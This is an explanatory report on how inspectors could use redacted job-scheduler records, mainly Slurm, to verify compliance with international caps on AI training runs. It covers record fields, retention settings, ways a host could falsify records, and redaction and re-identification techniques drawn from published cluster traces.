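# Inspecting redacted job-scheduler records at AI data centres

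## What job records are and why inspectors would want them

A job record is the entry that a computer cluster's scheduling software keeps for each piece of work the cluster runs. It shows who submitted the work, which machines it occupied, when it started and ended, and how it finished. Operators use these records to run their machines and bill their customers. Inspectors could use them to check compliance with an international agreement on AI, such as one that caps the size of training runs. The operator would first redact the records by removing or blurring details that identify its customers and their models. The method is still a proposal, but it combines techniques that engineers, auditors and arms inspectors already use for other purposes.

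### Accelerators, clusters and jobs

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, which are chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best known. A server, or node, often holds eight accelerators. Many nodes connected by a fast network form a cluster, and a data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters along with their power and cooling.

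Most clusters have many users, and a program called a scheduler, or workload manager, shares the machines among them. Slurm, Kubernetes and Google's in-house system Borg are examples. A user submits a job, which is a program to run and a request for a number of accelerators. The scheduler places the job in a queue, waits until enough nodes are free, reserves them and starts the program. It releases the nodes when the program finishes, crashes or runs out of time. The reserved accelerators are called the job's allocation, and they stay reserved whether or not the program is using them.

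A scheduler has to track all this to assign jobs to free machines, so a history of the cluster's use builds up as a by-product. A job that held 256 nodes of eight accelerators each from Monday noon to Thursday noon leaves a record of 2,048 accelerators held for 72 hours.

Inspectors would see job records under managed access, an arms control arrangement that lets the inspected party shield secrets unrelated to the agreement. In return, it must give the inspectors another way to satisfy themselves about whatever it has shielded.

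### What inspectors would ask and what the host would withhold

Inspectors would want to know how much computing power each job held, and whether any jobs are missing from the records. These questions follow a distinction that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* between checking that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They divide undeclared uses into unexplained activity at known data centres and activity at hidden ones. Job records can help only with known sites, because an operator hiding a data centre would not hand over its records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also leaves hidden facilities out of scope, and addresses the missing-job problem by requiring the operator to convince an auditor that no undeclared work ran on its cluster.

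Inspectors need both a complete list of jobs and accurate sizes for them. If a tenth of the jobs were missing, a forbidden run could be among them, even if the sizes of the rest were exact. A complete list with invented sizes could also hide a forbidden run by recording it as a small job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) outlines how to combine the two kinds of information. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets the other side verify it, and then shows that too few hours of chip time remain unexplained for a violation to have taken place. This is usually called compute accounting.

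The inspected state and its data-centre operator, together called the host here, have reasons to withhold much of the record. Baker and colleagues give top priority to protecting models, data and code from theft. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, writes in its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that the host would withhold information including model weights, training and customer data, evaluation sets and unrelated infrastructure details.

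A job record can reveal sensitive information even though it contains no weights or training data. The account name identifies a customer, and the name an engineer typed for the job may identify the model. From the size and dates of a large run, a rival can estimate roughly when to expect a new model. States also have some reason to fear the inspectors themselves. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, warn that governments would have strong incentives to misuse whatever access an oversight scheme gave them.

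The host may also want to hide its total capacity, because the sum over all its sites is a measure of national strength in AI. But inspectors, at least, need to know the total capacity of any cluster they inspect, because without it they cannot tell whether jobs are missing from the records.

### A cluster of 20,000 accelerators

Suppose the host declares a cluster of 20,000 accelerators, in 2,500 nodes of eight, and inspectors examine a period of 90 days. The natural unit for the records is the chip-hour, one accelerator allocated for one hour. The cluster's capacity over the period is 20,000 × 24 × 90, or 43.2 million chip-hours. The three-day job on 2,048 accelerators used 147,456 chip-hours, about a third of one per cent of that capacity.

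Chip-hours measure how long a job held the machines. Rules on AI training are more often based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed. The example agreement forbids any training run above 10^25 FLOP, an illustrative limit that matches a threshold in the EU's AI Act. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes that threshold.

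FLOP measures the total amount of computation, so an accelerator's speed is given in FLOP per second. Each accelerator in the example has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and can therefore perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in one chip-hour. At that speed, the whole cluster could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than fifteen times the limit.

Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a job achieves. It differs from the "busy" time shown on a dashboard, because a chip can be busy all day and still achieve only 40 per cent of its peak. Heim and colleagues assume 34 per cent utilisation in a calculation about Nvidia's H100 chip; this example uses a round 40 per cent. At that rate, a run that just reaches the limit needs 6.9 million chip-hours, compared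 with 2.8 million at 100 per cent. The 6.9 million chip-hours are 16 per cent of the cluster's capacity, equivalent to using the whole cluster for two weeks or about 3,200 accelerators for the full 90 days.

Inspectors can calculate chip-hours directly from a job record. To convert chip-hours to FLOP, they also need the chips' utilisation, which the record usually doesn't include, so they have to measure or assume it.

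### Where the idea stands

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments use information cloud companies already hold. They had domestic regulation in mind, particularly a US executive order, since revoked, under which providers were to report large training runs by foreign customers. To find out what companies record, they interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of companies including Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

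| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can customers falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing-related technical data | Hardware requested, hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster-level data | Power use, traffic between nodes | Yes | In part, by altering the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
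| Node-level data | Accelerator core use, memory bandwidth | Some do | In part, at a similar cost |
| Workload-level data | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Does not arise |

Job records are most similar to billing-related data, but they can be more detailed. A bill gives a customer's total use. Heim and colleagues point out that the same set of accelerators could serve one large training run, several small ones or a finished model answering users, and the total would be the same each time. The total therefore sets an upper limit on the size of any single run but doesn't show its actual size. Where the operator's own scheduler starts the jobs, its records break the total down by job.

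No major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices its customers' usage, so the survey's findings rest on interviews and policy documents. Ansari nonetheless rates provider metadata and billing records "currently deployable", the top of a four-point scale. Ansari considers incompleteness their main weakness, because each provider's data cover only its own customers and leave out machines that companies run on their own premises. Ansari adds that nobody has tested whether provider reporting stays accurate when someone is trying to cheat.

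Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, turn the idea into a procedure, which they call a compute provisioning audit. They wrote it for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs US export controls on AI chips, and mention international agreements as a later use. The bureau might, for instance, let a foreign cloud company buy American chips on condition that it sells no more than a set amount of computation to non-US customers. The audit would then run as follows:

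1. The provider gathers its cluster allocation logs and its billing or usage records for the period, links them to customer identifiers, and adds readings of utilisation or power draw where it has them.
2. It converts each customer's accelerator time into FLOP. If it has no measured utilisation, it uses a default figure or an estimate from power consumption.
3. It adds up all the jobs for each customer and compares the result with the accelerator-hours it billed.
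4. Twice a year it reports each customer's total to the bureau or to accredited auditors, with billing and utilisation records in support.

The cloud provider carries out all of these steps itself. It compares jobs with billed hours using only its own records, so the comparison would expose mistakes and careless fraud but not a provider that had altered both sets of records. Export officials care about who the customer is and how much computing it used in total, whereas treaty inspectors would need the size of each job but not the customer's name.

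Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit "novel", meaning that no export-control or other verification system yet uses it. They rate its effectiveness "medium", meaning that it offers meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get round it. They also call it "relatively invasive", their middle grade for access, which seems mild for a procedure built on customers' usage logs. They based these ratings on their own judgement rather than tests. They concede that most of their mechanisms depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or chip owner, who supplies the documents and could falsify them.

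A newer proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), calls for more detailed records. AI companies would log every workload with its GPU-hours, user, chip type and time window, and in many cases its model and data. They would publish how they divide their computing power between research and other uses, and a third-party auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a verified slowdown of AI would create. They estimate that extra safeguards could reduce the error to about 6 per cent.

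As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have given inspectors job records, redacted or otherwise, and tested what they could establish from them. The experiments under way concern hardware. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used recordings of the electric current that GPUs drew to tell forbidden training from declared work. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s that taps network traffic and reruns declared computations. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the closest thing to a field trial, on a working cluster at a government-funded research institute. The institute runs the red team, which attacks the system to find its weaknesses, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. That trial tests hardware-based mechanisms and does not include scheduler logs.

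Work on the inspections themselves is still desk research. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari drew their recommendations in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* from a database of 33 past arms-control treaties. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, concludes that practical arrangements acceptable to the US and China need more research and testing.

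### Deceptive customers and deceptive hosts

Job records can mislead because a customer has deceived the operator, or because the operator is deceiving the inspectors. The literature on cloud regulation deals mostly with customers, who might give a false name, spread a training run over several accounts or providers, or disguise training as some other kind of work. Billing data help because they record how many accelerators a customer had and for how long, though the customer can still lie about who it is. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find these data very hard or impossible to alter, because the provider's own systems produce them.

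That protection disappears when the operator lies, since the operator controls the systems that produce the data. Heim and colleagues recognise this danger where the cloud provider and the AI developer are one firm or close partners, and write of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". The danger is greater under an international agreement, because the state itself may be cheating. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheating would come from well-resourced states, and Baker and colleagues look for methods that work even against a state determined to conceal a violation. Such a state could order its data centres to help, so it is safest to treat the state and its data centres as a single party.

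Faked evidence is a realistic concern for inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines already smuggled to China, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Faking job records would take less effort than building dummy servers, because it only requires editing a database.

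In the example cluster, a host that had carried out a forbidden run of 6.9 million chip-hours could delete its record and list the accelerators as idle. It could also split the record into a hundred entries of about 69,000 chip-hours each, under different customers, so that each was smaller than the three-day job on 2,048 accelerators. The file the inspectors receive might not show that either change had been made. After a deletion, though, the host would have to explain why 16 per cent of the cluster was idle on top of its ordinary downtime, when Dean and Larsen's illustrative company has only 7 per cent idle in total. The hundred false entries would create no extra idle time to explain, because every chip-hour would still be assigned to a job.

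## Which records a scheduler keeps and what they leave out

How easily a host could delete or split a job record depends on which program writes the record, where that program stores it and who can change it afterwards. Slurm is a good scheduler to examine because its code and manuals are public and it is widely used. According to Nvidia, which bought Slurm's developer SchedMD in December 2025, it runs on more than half of the world's top 100 supercomputers, and AI developers use it to manage training. Slurm's controller, slurmctld, decides which job gets which nodes. A second program, the accounting daemon slurmdbd, stores the controller's reports in a MySQL or MariaDB database.

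### One job from submission to end

Suppose a customer trains a model on 1,024 of the example cluster's 2,500 nodes (8,192 accelerators) for 30 days. One of the customer's engineers writes a short script that starts the training program, then submits the script with Slurm's sbatch command. The command sends the controller the engineer's user number and the size of the allocation the job needs. According to SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide*, the controller then runs any plug-ins the site has installed to modify requests, checks that the user may make this one, and replies almost at once with a job number, even if the job has to wait.

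When the job's turn comes, the controller picks nodes for it, based partly on how the network connects them. On some clusters, it can stop lower-priority jobs to make room. The controller sends a start message to the accounting daemon, which opens an entry in the database. Meanwhile, a program called slurmd on each node starts the training processes. The controller isn't directly involved in that launch, so its messages contain the list of nodes it granted but very little about the computation that ran on them.

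When the job ends, the controller sends the accounting daemon a completion message, and the entry gains an end time, a final state and an exit code. The entry stays in the database after the job has gone.

Users and administrators read these entries with a command called sacct. According to SchedMD's *sacct* manual, ordinary users see only their own jobs by default, while the system's root user sees everyone's. Unless the user specifies dates, the command lists only jobs since midnight. Inspectors who asked only for "the sacct output" could therefore receive less than a day of records.

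Messages can also be lost on the way to the database. If the accounting daemon stops responding, the controller queues its messages and delivers them later, but SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* warns that the controller starts dropping messages once the queue is full. A long outage could therefore leave a job with no end time or no entry at all.

### What one record contains

The sacct command can print about 120 fields for each job. The table shows the ones that matter most to inspectors, with invented entries for the 30-day job. The inspection period in the example runs from 1 July to 28 September 2026.

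| Field | Meaning | Entry for the example job | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JobID | Job number | 481207 | Controller |
| User | Login name | kosei | Login system |
| Account | Account the job ran under | northlake-pretraining | User, from those the site permits |
| JobName | Label for the job | heron4-pretrain | User |
| Comment | Free text, if the site stores it | project-id:heron-v4.0-pretrain | User |
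| Submit | Time of submission | 2026-07-06T09:14:22 | Controller |
| Start | Start of the allocation | 2026-07-07T00:00:00 | Controller |
| End | End of the allocation | 2026-08-06T00:00:00 | Controller |
| Elapsed | Running time | 30-00:00:00 | Calculated |
| NodeList | Nodes in the allocation | gpu[0001-1024] | Controller |
| AllocTRES | Resources in the allocation | node=1024, gres/gpu=8192, plus processors and memory | Controller |
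| State | How the job ended | COMPLETED | Controller |
| ExitCode | Success or error code | 0:0 | The job's script |
| Restarts | Times Slurm put the job back in the queue | 0 | Controller |
| SubmitLine | The full submission command | sbatch -A northlake-pretraining -N 1024 --gres=gpu:8 train_heron4.sh | User |
| WorkDir | Directory the job ran in | /data/northlake/heron4 | User |
| Batch script | The submitted script, if the site stores it | Text of train_heron4.sh | User |

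The job held 8,192 accelerators for 720 hours, or 5,898,240 chip-hours, which is just under 14 per cent of the cluster's capacity over the 90 days. The main entry has smaller entries beneath it for the job's steps, the separate programs that ran inside the allocation. One entry covers the script itself, and each program that the script launched with Slurm's srun command has its own.

Administrators have to turn on much of this record-keeping. SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual for Slurm's main configuration file, shows that accounting is off until an administrator chooses where to store the records. Even then, Slurm counts processors, memory and nodes by default but not GPUs. If a site had never turned on GPU tracking, the example record would list 1,024 nodes and no GPUs. Inspectors could multiply the number of nodes by eight to get the number of GPUs, but only if the job had whole nodes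 to itself. Another setting, "nojobs", stops Slurm from recording jobs while leaving other accounting functions available.

### How names, comments and scripts expose models

The controller produces the entries that inspectors need most, such as times and nodes, while users write most of the entries that reveal sensitive information. In the example record, the account name identifies the customer as Northlake, and the job name shows that Northlake was training a model called Heron 4. The directory and the submission command repeat both facts, so hiding only the name fields would not conceal either fact.

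Some sites put model details in the records on purpose. AWS's *Job Tagging Strategy (Project-ID)*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends using Slurm's comment field to track how much each version of a model costs. Each comment gives the product, version and stage. One example, "llm-v2.1-pretrain", marks the long first phase of training, and "llm-v2.1-sft" and "llm-v2.1-rlhf" mark later phases that refine the model's behaviour. The guide includes a script that blocks any job submitted without such a label. A rival with a year of these comments could work out how many versions a company had trained and how it divided its computing power among the stages.

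Inspectors can't rely on the same labels to tell training from other work, because Slurm doesn't check the text, as AWS points out, and a user can change the comment on their own job after it has ended. A customer or a host could label a training run as an evaluation.

Stored scripts are even more sensitive, because a training script can contain the path to the data, the size of the model and the settings for the run. A separate option saves the job's environment variables, which sometimes include passwords. Both options are off by default, so many clusters will have no stored scripts for inspectors to ask about.

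### How long Slurm keeps its records

Slurm deletes job records only if an administrator sets a time limit, which large sites have good reason to do because databases grow. Slurm can archive entries by copying them to a file before deleting them from the database, but archiving is also off by default. SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual for the accounting daemon's settings, includes a sample configuration that turns on archiving for only some kinds of entry and sets the limits below.

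| Kind of entry | Time before deletion in the sample | Archived first? |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 12 months | Yes |
| Job steps | 1 month | No |
| Periods when a job was suspended | 1 month | No |
| Node events, such as breakdowns | 1 month | Yes |
| Reservations | 1 month | Yes |
| Administrative changes | 12 months | No |

These limits would cause trouble for a 90-day inspection. By the end of September, a cluster with the sample settings would have deleted July's node events from its database. It would delete the example job's step entries on 1 October, three days after the period closed, with no archive to recover them from. Archives can also be lost, because Slurm writes them to /tmp by default, and many Linux systems empty that directory when they restart.

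Slurm can now delete stored scripts earlier than the job records they belong to. Nielsen, a senior computing officer at the Technical University of Denmark, told other Slurm users that version 26.05, released in May 2026, added separate deletion limits for scripts and environment variables. Previously, both accumulated without limit and could slow the database. A host with complete job records but no scripts may therefore have deleted the scripts as routine maintenance.

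### Kubernetes and in-house schedulers

Kubernetes, the other widely used system, was designed to keep services running and has no direct equivalent of Slurm's job history. It stores a user's description of the work as a workload object, then creates pods, which are groups of one or more containers that run on a node. While the pod objects exist, they show which node each pod used, how many accelerators it requested and when it started. Finished objects can remain for some time, but deleting a job normally deletes its pod objects too.

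Two other sources, events and audit logs, can fill in part of the history. Events are short notices, for example that Kubernetes has assigned a pod to a node, and they expire after one hour by default. Audit logs record requests to the system's central server, including who created or deleted an object. They are the best source for reconstructing past work, but Kubernetes writes none until an administrator supplies an audit policy. Queueing add-ons such as Kueue, which hold a large job back until enough accelerators are free, also create objects that show when the job was admitted, but these usually disappear with the job. Inspectors would need the operator to copy all these records to lasting storage from the first day of the period.

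Commercial platforms built on Kubernetes may keep a fuller history. One is Run:ai, which divides GPUs among AI workloads. Nvidia (2026) released Run:ai's full code as open source in October, so both parties to an agreement could study how it produces its records.

Operators can also run Slurm and its accounting inside Kubernetes with a set of tools called Slinky. Microsoft's *Run Slurm on Kubernetes with Slinky* describes a tested deployment that keeps jobs and accounting running when the main controller fails. But accounting is optional, and Nvidia's *Slurm Accounting*, part of the documentation for a tool that sets up such clusters, lists "disabled" as the default. If the operator enables accounting, the tool's health check submits a small job and queries sacct until the finished record appears. This confirms that records get from the controller to the database, but not that every job is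 recorded, because work that someone starts directly in Kubernetes would not appear in Slurm's records.

Some large developers write their own schedulers. Google has Borg, and Ai2, a non-profit AI laboratory, has built one for its research clusters. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes a system with time budgets and time-slicing, in which jobs take turns on the same accelerators. It distinguishes availability, the share of time the hardware is healthy and ready, from occupancy, which concerns how much of that time jobs fill. Inspectors would want both figures. Time-slicing could lead them to overcount usage, because two jobs that alternate on the same chips for a day could each appear to have used them for 24 hours. Inspectors would first need the operator of any in-house system to define each field and explain when the software writes it.

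### What the records leave out

Even complete and accurate Slurm records show what hardware was allocated to a job, not how much computation the job did. Record 481207 would look much the same if the training program had hung on the second day and left 8,192 accelerators waiting for the next four weeks. Slurm can collect some evidence of use if a site turns on GPU tracking, which adds fields for GPU memory and GPU utilisation. The utilisation field shows only how busy the chips were, so inspectors cannot convert it directly into FLOP. Slurm can also record energy use, but this is off by default and is accurate for a job only if no other job shares its nodes. Slurm stores these measurements in the entries for a job's steps, so if an administrator exports only the main entry for each job, Slurm prints the utilisation figures as zero.

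Restarts split one training run into several records. A run on 8,192 accelerators is likely to meet hardware faults within 30 days, so the single unbroken record in the example is a simplification. Suppose nodes failed on the ninth and twenty-first days and Slurm requeued the job each time. The database would then contain three entries for job 481207, covering 9, 12 and 9 days if the waits between them were negligible. The submit time changes at each restart, and a search by job number returns only the latest entry unless the user requests duplicates. Inspectors who saw only that entry would count 1.8 million chip-hours instead of 5.9 million.

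Such splits are part of normal operation. In April, AWS (2026) added a feature to its managed Slurm service that automatically requeues jobs at the highest priority after a node fault. Software errors can also create extra records in the database, and SchedMD's notes for Slurm 25.11.5 include a bug that did so by running the requeue procedure twice. If engineers instead submit a new job that resumes from the last saved copy of the model, its record has a different job number. Only the name, comment or script might connect it to the earlier record, and those are the fields the host most wants to hide.

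A long allocation can also contain a scheduler of its own. "A Slurm job is just a resource allocation," according to SchedMD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and some users run thousands of steps inside one job. Slurm records steps started through its own commands, up to any limit the site has set. It does not record the individual tasks handed out by a separate program such as Ray, an open-source system that distributes Python tasks across machines. An engineer can start Ray on all 1,024 nodes and run hundreds of experiments over 30 days, and Slurm's database might contain one job with a few steps. An allocation labelled as a service for answering users' questions could also contain a forbidden training run.

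Reservations raise a similar problem. A Slurm reservation sets nodes aside for particular users or accounts for a period, and Slurm records how much of that time no job used. A cloud provider may also rent machines to a customer for months and let the customer install its own scheduler. The provider's records would then show one long rental, and the customer would hold the job records.

Slurm has no record of work on machines outside its control. The example cluster's count of 2,500 nodes is the number the host declared. If the building contained another 300 that the host had never added to Slurm, the job database would not show them. Nodes can also leave Slurm's control temporarily when administrators take them out of service for repair, and administrators can then log in and run programs directly. Slurm records the reason for each outage and its start and end times, so a long period of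 reported repairs on many nodes at once is worth questioning.

The event history also has gaps. SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the manual for the tool that administers the database, explains that Slurm can take a single device out of service while the rest of its node keeps working. Slurm creates no event for a withdrawn GPU unless the site has turned on GPU tracking. When the controller goes down, Slurm marks the cluster's idle resources as unavailable only if the site has chosen that option; otherwise, the outage can look like ordinary idle time.

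### How administrators can change the records

SchedMD built Slurm's accounting for sites that trust their own administrators. An administrator can use the sacctmgr tool to overwrite the resources recorded for a finished job. According to the manual, "This is permanent, the original value will be lost afterwards." However, the manual's later list of the only fields that anyone can change after a job ends does not include resources. If the host cut the example job's accelerators from 8,192 to 512, its total would fall from 5.9 million chip-hours to 368,640. A careless edit like this would contradict the rest of the record, because the node list would still contain 1,024 nodes.

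An ordinary repair can do more damage. When a completion message never reaches the database, the job appears to run for ever and is known in Slurm as a runaway job. Slurm's built-in fix sets the end time to the latest of the submission, eligibility and start times, which is normally the start time if the job had begun running. A 30-day job would then appear as "completed" with a duration of zero. An administrator who used the fix after an outage could erase millions of chip-hours from the records by accident, or do so deliberately by causing the outage first.

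Administrators can also delete old entries through the purge settings and load archived entries back into the database. SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11* describe a new option that disables the archive and load commands, which would block one way to add false entries. According to the manual, Slurm's log of administrative transactions covers changes to accounts, clusters and resources, among other things, but the manual doesn't mention edits to finished jobs. Anyone with the database password could bypass Slurm and edit the tables directly. The host holds that password, so inspectors need a way to detect changes that doesn't depend on Slurm.

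### Who maintains Slurm

Inspectors and hosts would both have to trust Slurm, the code that produces the records, and a single American chip company, Nvidia, now directs its development. Nvidia has promised to keep Slurm open source and neutral between hardware makers. In April, Jacobsen told users in *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (2026) that Nvidia would support all of SchedMD's products and that major versions would continue to appear every six months. In August, Nvidia engineer McMullan signed the notice for a routine update, *Slurm version 26.05.3 is now available* (2026).

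The purchase worried some users. Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters that AI and supercomputing specialists saw it as a test of whether Nvidia would treat rival chipmakers fairly. US Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the energy and defence secretaries about the national security risks, according to Open Source For You's *US Flags Risks In Nvidia's Open Source Slurm Play*. A Chinese host might worry instead that software from a US company could reveal more about its cluster than the agreement allows.

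Open source code eases that fear, because the host's engineers can read it and compile it themselves. It reassures inspectors less, because Slurm's licence lets anyone modify the program, and a host could run a version that omits certain jobs. Nvidia (2026) warns in its support terms for Slurm that it may not support modified versions, but a site can still run one. The two sides would need to agree on a version, confirm that the cluster was running it, and repeat both steps after each update.

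They would also have to examine the operating system, the database and any plug-ins the site has added, because Slurm's records depend on them too. Most Slurm sites also rely on a separate program, MUNGE, to confirm who is sending each message. In February 2026, SchedMD warned of a flaw in MUNGE that could let an attacker obtain its secret key, and advised sites to treat it as seriously as a flaw that gives a local user full control of a machine.

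### What inspectors should request

Inspectors should make their request before the 90 days begin, because the host may have to change its settings to preserve the evidence. For a Slurm cluster, the request should cover these items, with redactions that the two sides have agreed:

- **Job and step entries.** The host should export every entry that overlaps the period, for all users, with explicit dates and with duplicates from restarts. It should give the true start and end times of jobs that cross the boundaries of the period, because sacct has an option that cuts them off there.
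- **Suspensions.** These show when a job gave up its processors to others, and they help to prevent double counting.
- **Node-state history.** This should include every node added, removed or taken out of service, with the reason and the person responsible. On rented cloud machines, Slurm can also record which cloud instance stood behind each node.
- **Reservations.** The entries should show the nodes, the dates, the accounts with access and the unused time.
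- **Configuration changes.** Inspectors need dated copies of Slurm's configuration files and plug-ins, the transaction log and the software version. The files show whether the site was recording jobs and tracking GPUs throughout the period.
- **Purge and archive settings.** The host should suspend deletion until the inspection is over and supply any archives it has already made.
- **Logs from the controller and accounting daemon.** These can reveal outages and lost messages. Slurm can also log who sent each request to the accounting daemon, and AWS now offers scheduler audit logs on its managed service. Some sites keep a separate job-completion log, which SchedMD considers probably redundant but which would give inspectors a second copy to compare.
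- **Records from inner schedulers.** For any allocation above an agreed size, the host should say whether Ray, Kubernetes or a customer's own scheduler ran inside it, and provide that system's records.
- **A list of accelerators outside Slurm.** It should cover spare and test machines, nodes under repair and those rented out whole.

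## Deciding what to hide in each record

Inspectors would learn far more from the items on that list than an agreement entitles them to know, so the two sides have to decide, field by field, what the host may hide. Companies and laboratories face a similar decision when they publish cluster records for researchers. Google's 2011 release is the best-documented case, because its engineers explained how they disguised the data and how an outsider might see through the disguise.

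### Google's 2011 trace

A trace is a file that lists what a scheduler did over some period. Researchers use traces to test new scheduling methods on real work. The Google trace that Wilkes announced in *More Google Cluster Data* (2011) covers 29 days on a cluster of about 11,000 machines.

Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein (2012), in *Obfuscatory obscanturism*, describe how they prepared it. Personal privacy worried them little, because the jobs belonged to Google's own services and employees. Their concerns were commercial. A trace might expose an unreleased product or give rivals a performance target. It might also show which components Google bought in bulk, so that a competitor could bid up the price. They considered the total size of a company's computing resources more sensitive still. They had four techniques to choose from:

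- Culling leaves out whole fields, such as free text that might contain a product name.
- Subsetting releases only some of the records, such as those from one cluster.
- Transformation replaces a value with another that preserves something useful about it.
- Aggregation publishes a summary, such as the typical time between jobs, in place of the individual entries.

The engineers replaced job and user names using a keyed hash, a function that turns a name and a secret key into a fixed-length string. The same name always produces the same string, so researchers could see which jobs belonged together. Nobody without the key could recover a name or test a guess. Each type of field had its own key, so nobody could match strings between fields.

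Researchers wanted to know which software versions were newer, so the engineers sorted the versions and numbered them. Versions 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0, for example, became 1, 2 and 3. They divided processor and memory figures by the capacity of the largest machine, which gave that machine a size of 1.0, and then reduced the number of digits. They left times unchanged, along with some measures of processor efficiency that they thought would be useless in any other form.

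### How outsiders could undo the redactions

Reiss and colleagues expected that rescaling would probably not hide actual processor use. Many programs keep exactly one processor core fully busy, so a chart of processor use across all tasks has a spike at one core. Rescaling moves the spike to a different number but doesn't remove it, and anyone who finds it can convert every other figure back into cores. The spike was still visible when the engineers rounded the figures to a fifth of a core, but they released the rescaled figures anyway.

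AI clusters would have the same problem. *OmniPilot* (2026), a paper on a tool for choosing hardware to run language models, reports that 43 per cent of demand on the cluster it examined was for jobs using one Nvidia H100, and 38 per cent was for jobs using one A100. In a rescaled file from that cluster, the most common job size would correspond to one GPU.

Adding random noise to the usage figures offers little protection, because an outsider can average it away. If a job's 100 tasks all use about the same amount of processor time, and the operator adds independent noise of 20 per cent to each figure, the average of the 100 is off by only about 2 per cent. Transforming the figures with a secret nonlinear function also fails when the data include totals. If two tasks each listed as 5 together fill a machine whose capacity is listed as 7, then 7 stands for twice as much as 5, and an outsider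 with enough such sums can work out the whole function.

Times are risky because readers can match them to outside events. Reiss and colleagues give the example of Gmail, which a reader could identify by matching a burst of failed tasks to the date of a publicised outage. Daily and weekly rhythms can also distinguish one kind of service from another. Counting time from an arbitrary starting point can make the matching harder. Google's trace does this, but its download page, *ClusterData2011 2* by Wilkes and Reiss, gives the starting point as 19:00 US Eastern time on 1 May 2011.

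The engineers also considered differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that published results would be almost equally likely with or without any single record. A system achieves this by adding calibrated noise to counts and totals. But the totals stay roughly correct by design, and competitors often want those totals.

### What later releases hid

Later releases mostly followed similar rules. In *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) published Slurm records with disguised job, user and node identifiers. They omitted job names and working directories but kept start and end times. In *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset*, Cochard and Simon (2026) cite Google's paper as their guide. Their file lists almost 45 million jobs from a French physics centre, identifies users and accounts by number, and gives times to the second.

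Shanghai AI Lab's *AcmeTrace* covers two clusters that the lab used to develop language models in 2023. Its sample entries show how someone could identify a user despite a hashed name. User u5907 submitted an eight-GPU job at 00:18 on 1 March. The job failed after about two minutes, and the user soon submitted another, which ran for 45 minutes. A colleague who remembered that night could identify u5907 and then look up everything else the user ran in six months.

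The largest recent release comes from Alibaba. In *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe six months of records covering 155,410 GPUs and 81 of the company's departments. They reduced job priorities to two classes, replaced the names of non-Nvidia chips with labels such as "XPU-A", and counted days from the start of the trace. Their paper weakens some of these redactions by reporting that XPU-A initially ran generative AI at 80 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's H20, and that use of the chip rose sharply around day 120, after Alibaba released software to speed it up. Anyone who found that software's release date could roughly date the rest of the file.

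Alibaba's trace has no power readings, but *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026), a study from Louisiana State University, estimated the fleet's electricity demand from published power ratings and GPU use. The estimate averaged about 56 megawatts, with a range of 46 to 69, and rose by 39 per cent between the first and last weeks. A calculation like this would be useful to inspectors, but also to a rival who wanted to know how fast Alibaba was growing.

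Free text is the hardest part of a record to redact. Maheshwari, Skluzacek and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudonymization at Scale*, replaced names throughout 175 million lines of data from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They found user names inside file paths, user names cut short by old software, and project names in mixed capitals. In their hypothetical example, a user named Joseph Smith has the login name "joesmith" and keeps his work in a directory called "joe". Replacing only the login name would leave the directory name visible, but replacing every "joe" would also change the name of a text editor that appears in the data. *The Workflow Trace Archive* (2019) offers tools that hide file paths, addresses and listed keywords, but a keyword tool removes only the words someone thought to list.

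As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tried to re-identify the customers in an AI cluster's trace. The closest work concerns event logs, which list the timed steps of a business or medical process. *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (2021) describes two attacks that would also work on job records. A linkage attack combines the log with something the attacker already knows, as in the Gmail example. An intersection attack compares two logs. If two hospitals publish records with patients' ages in 20-year bands, a patient who attended both may not be identifiable from either file alone, but may be the only person who matches records in both. A company that rented from two inspected data centres would be exposed in the same way.

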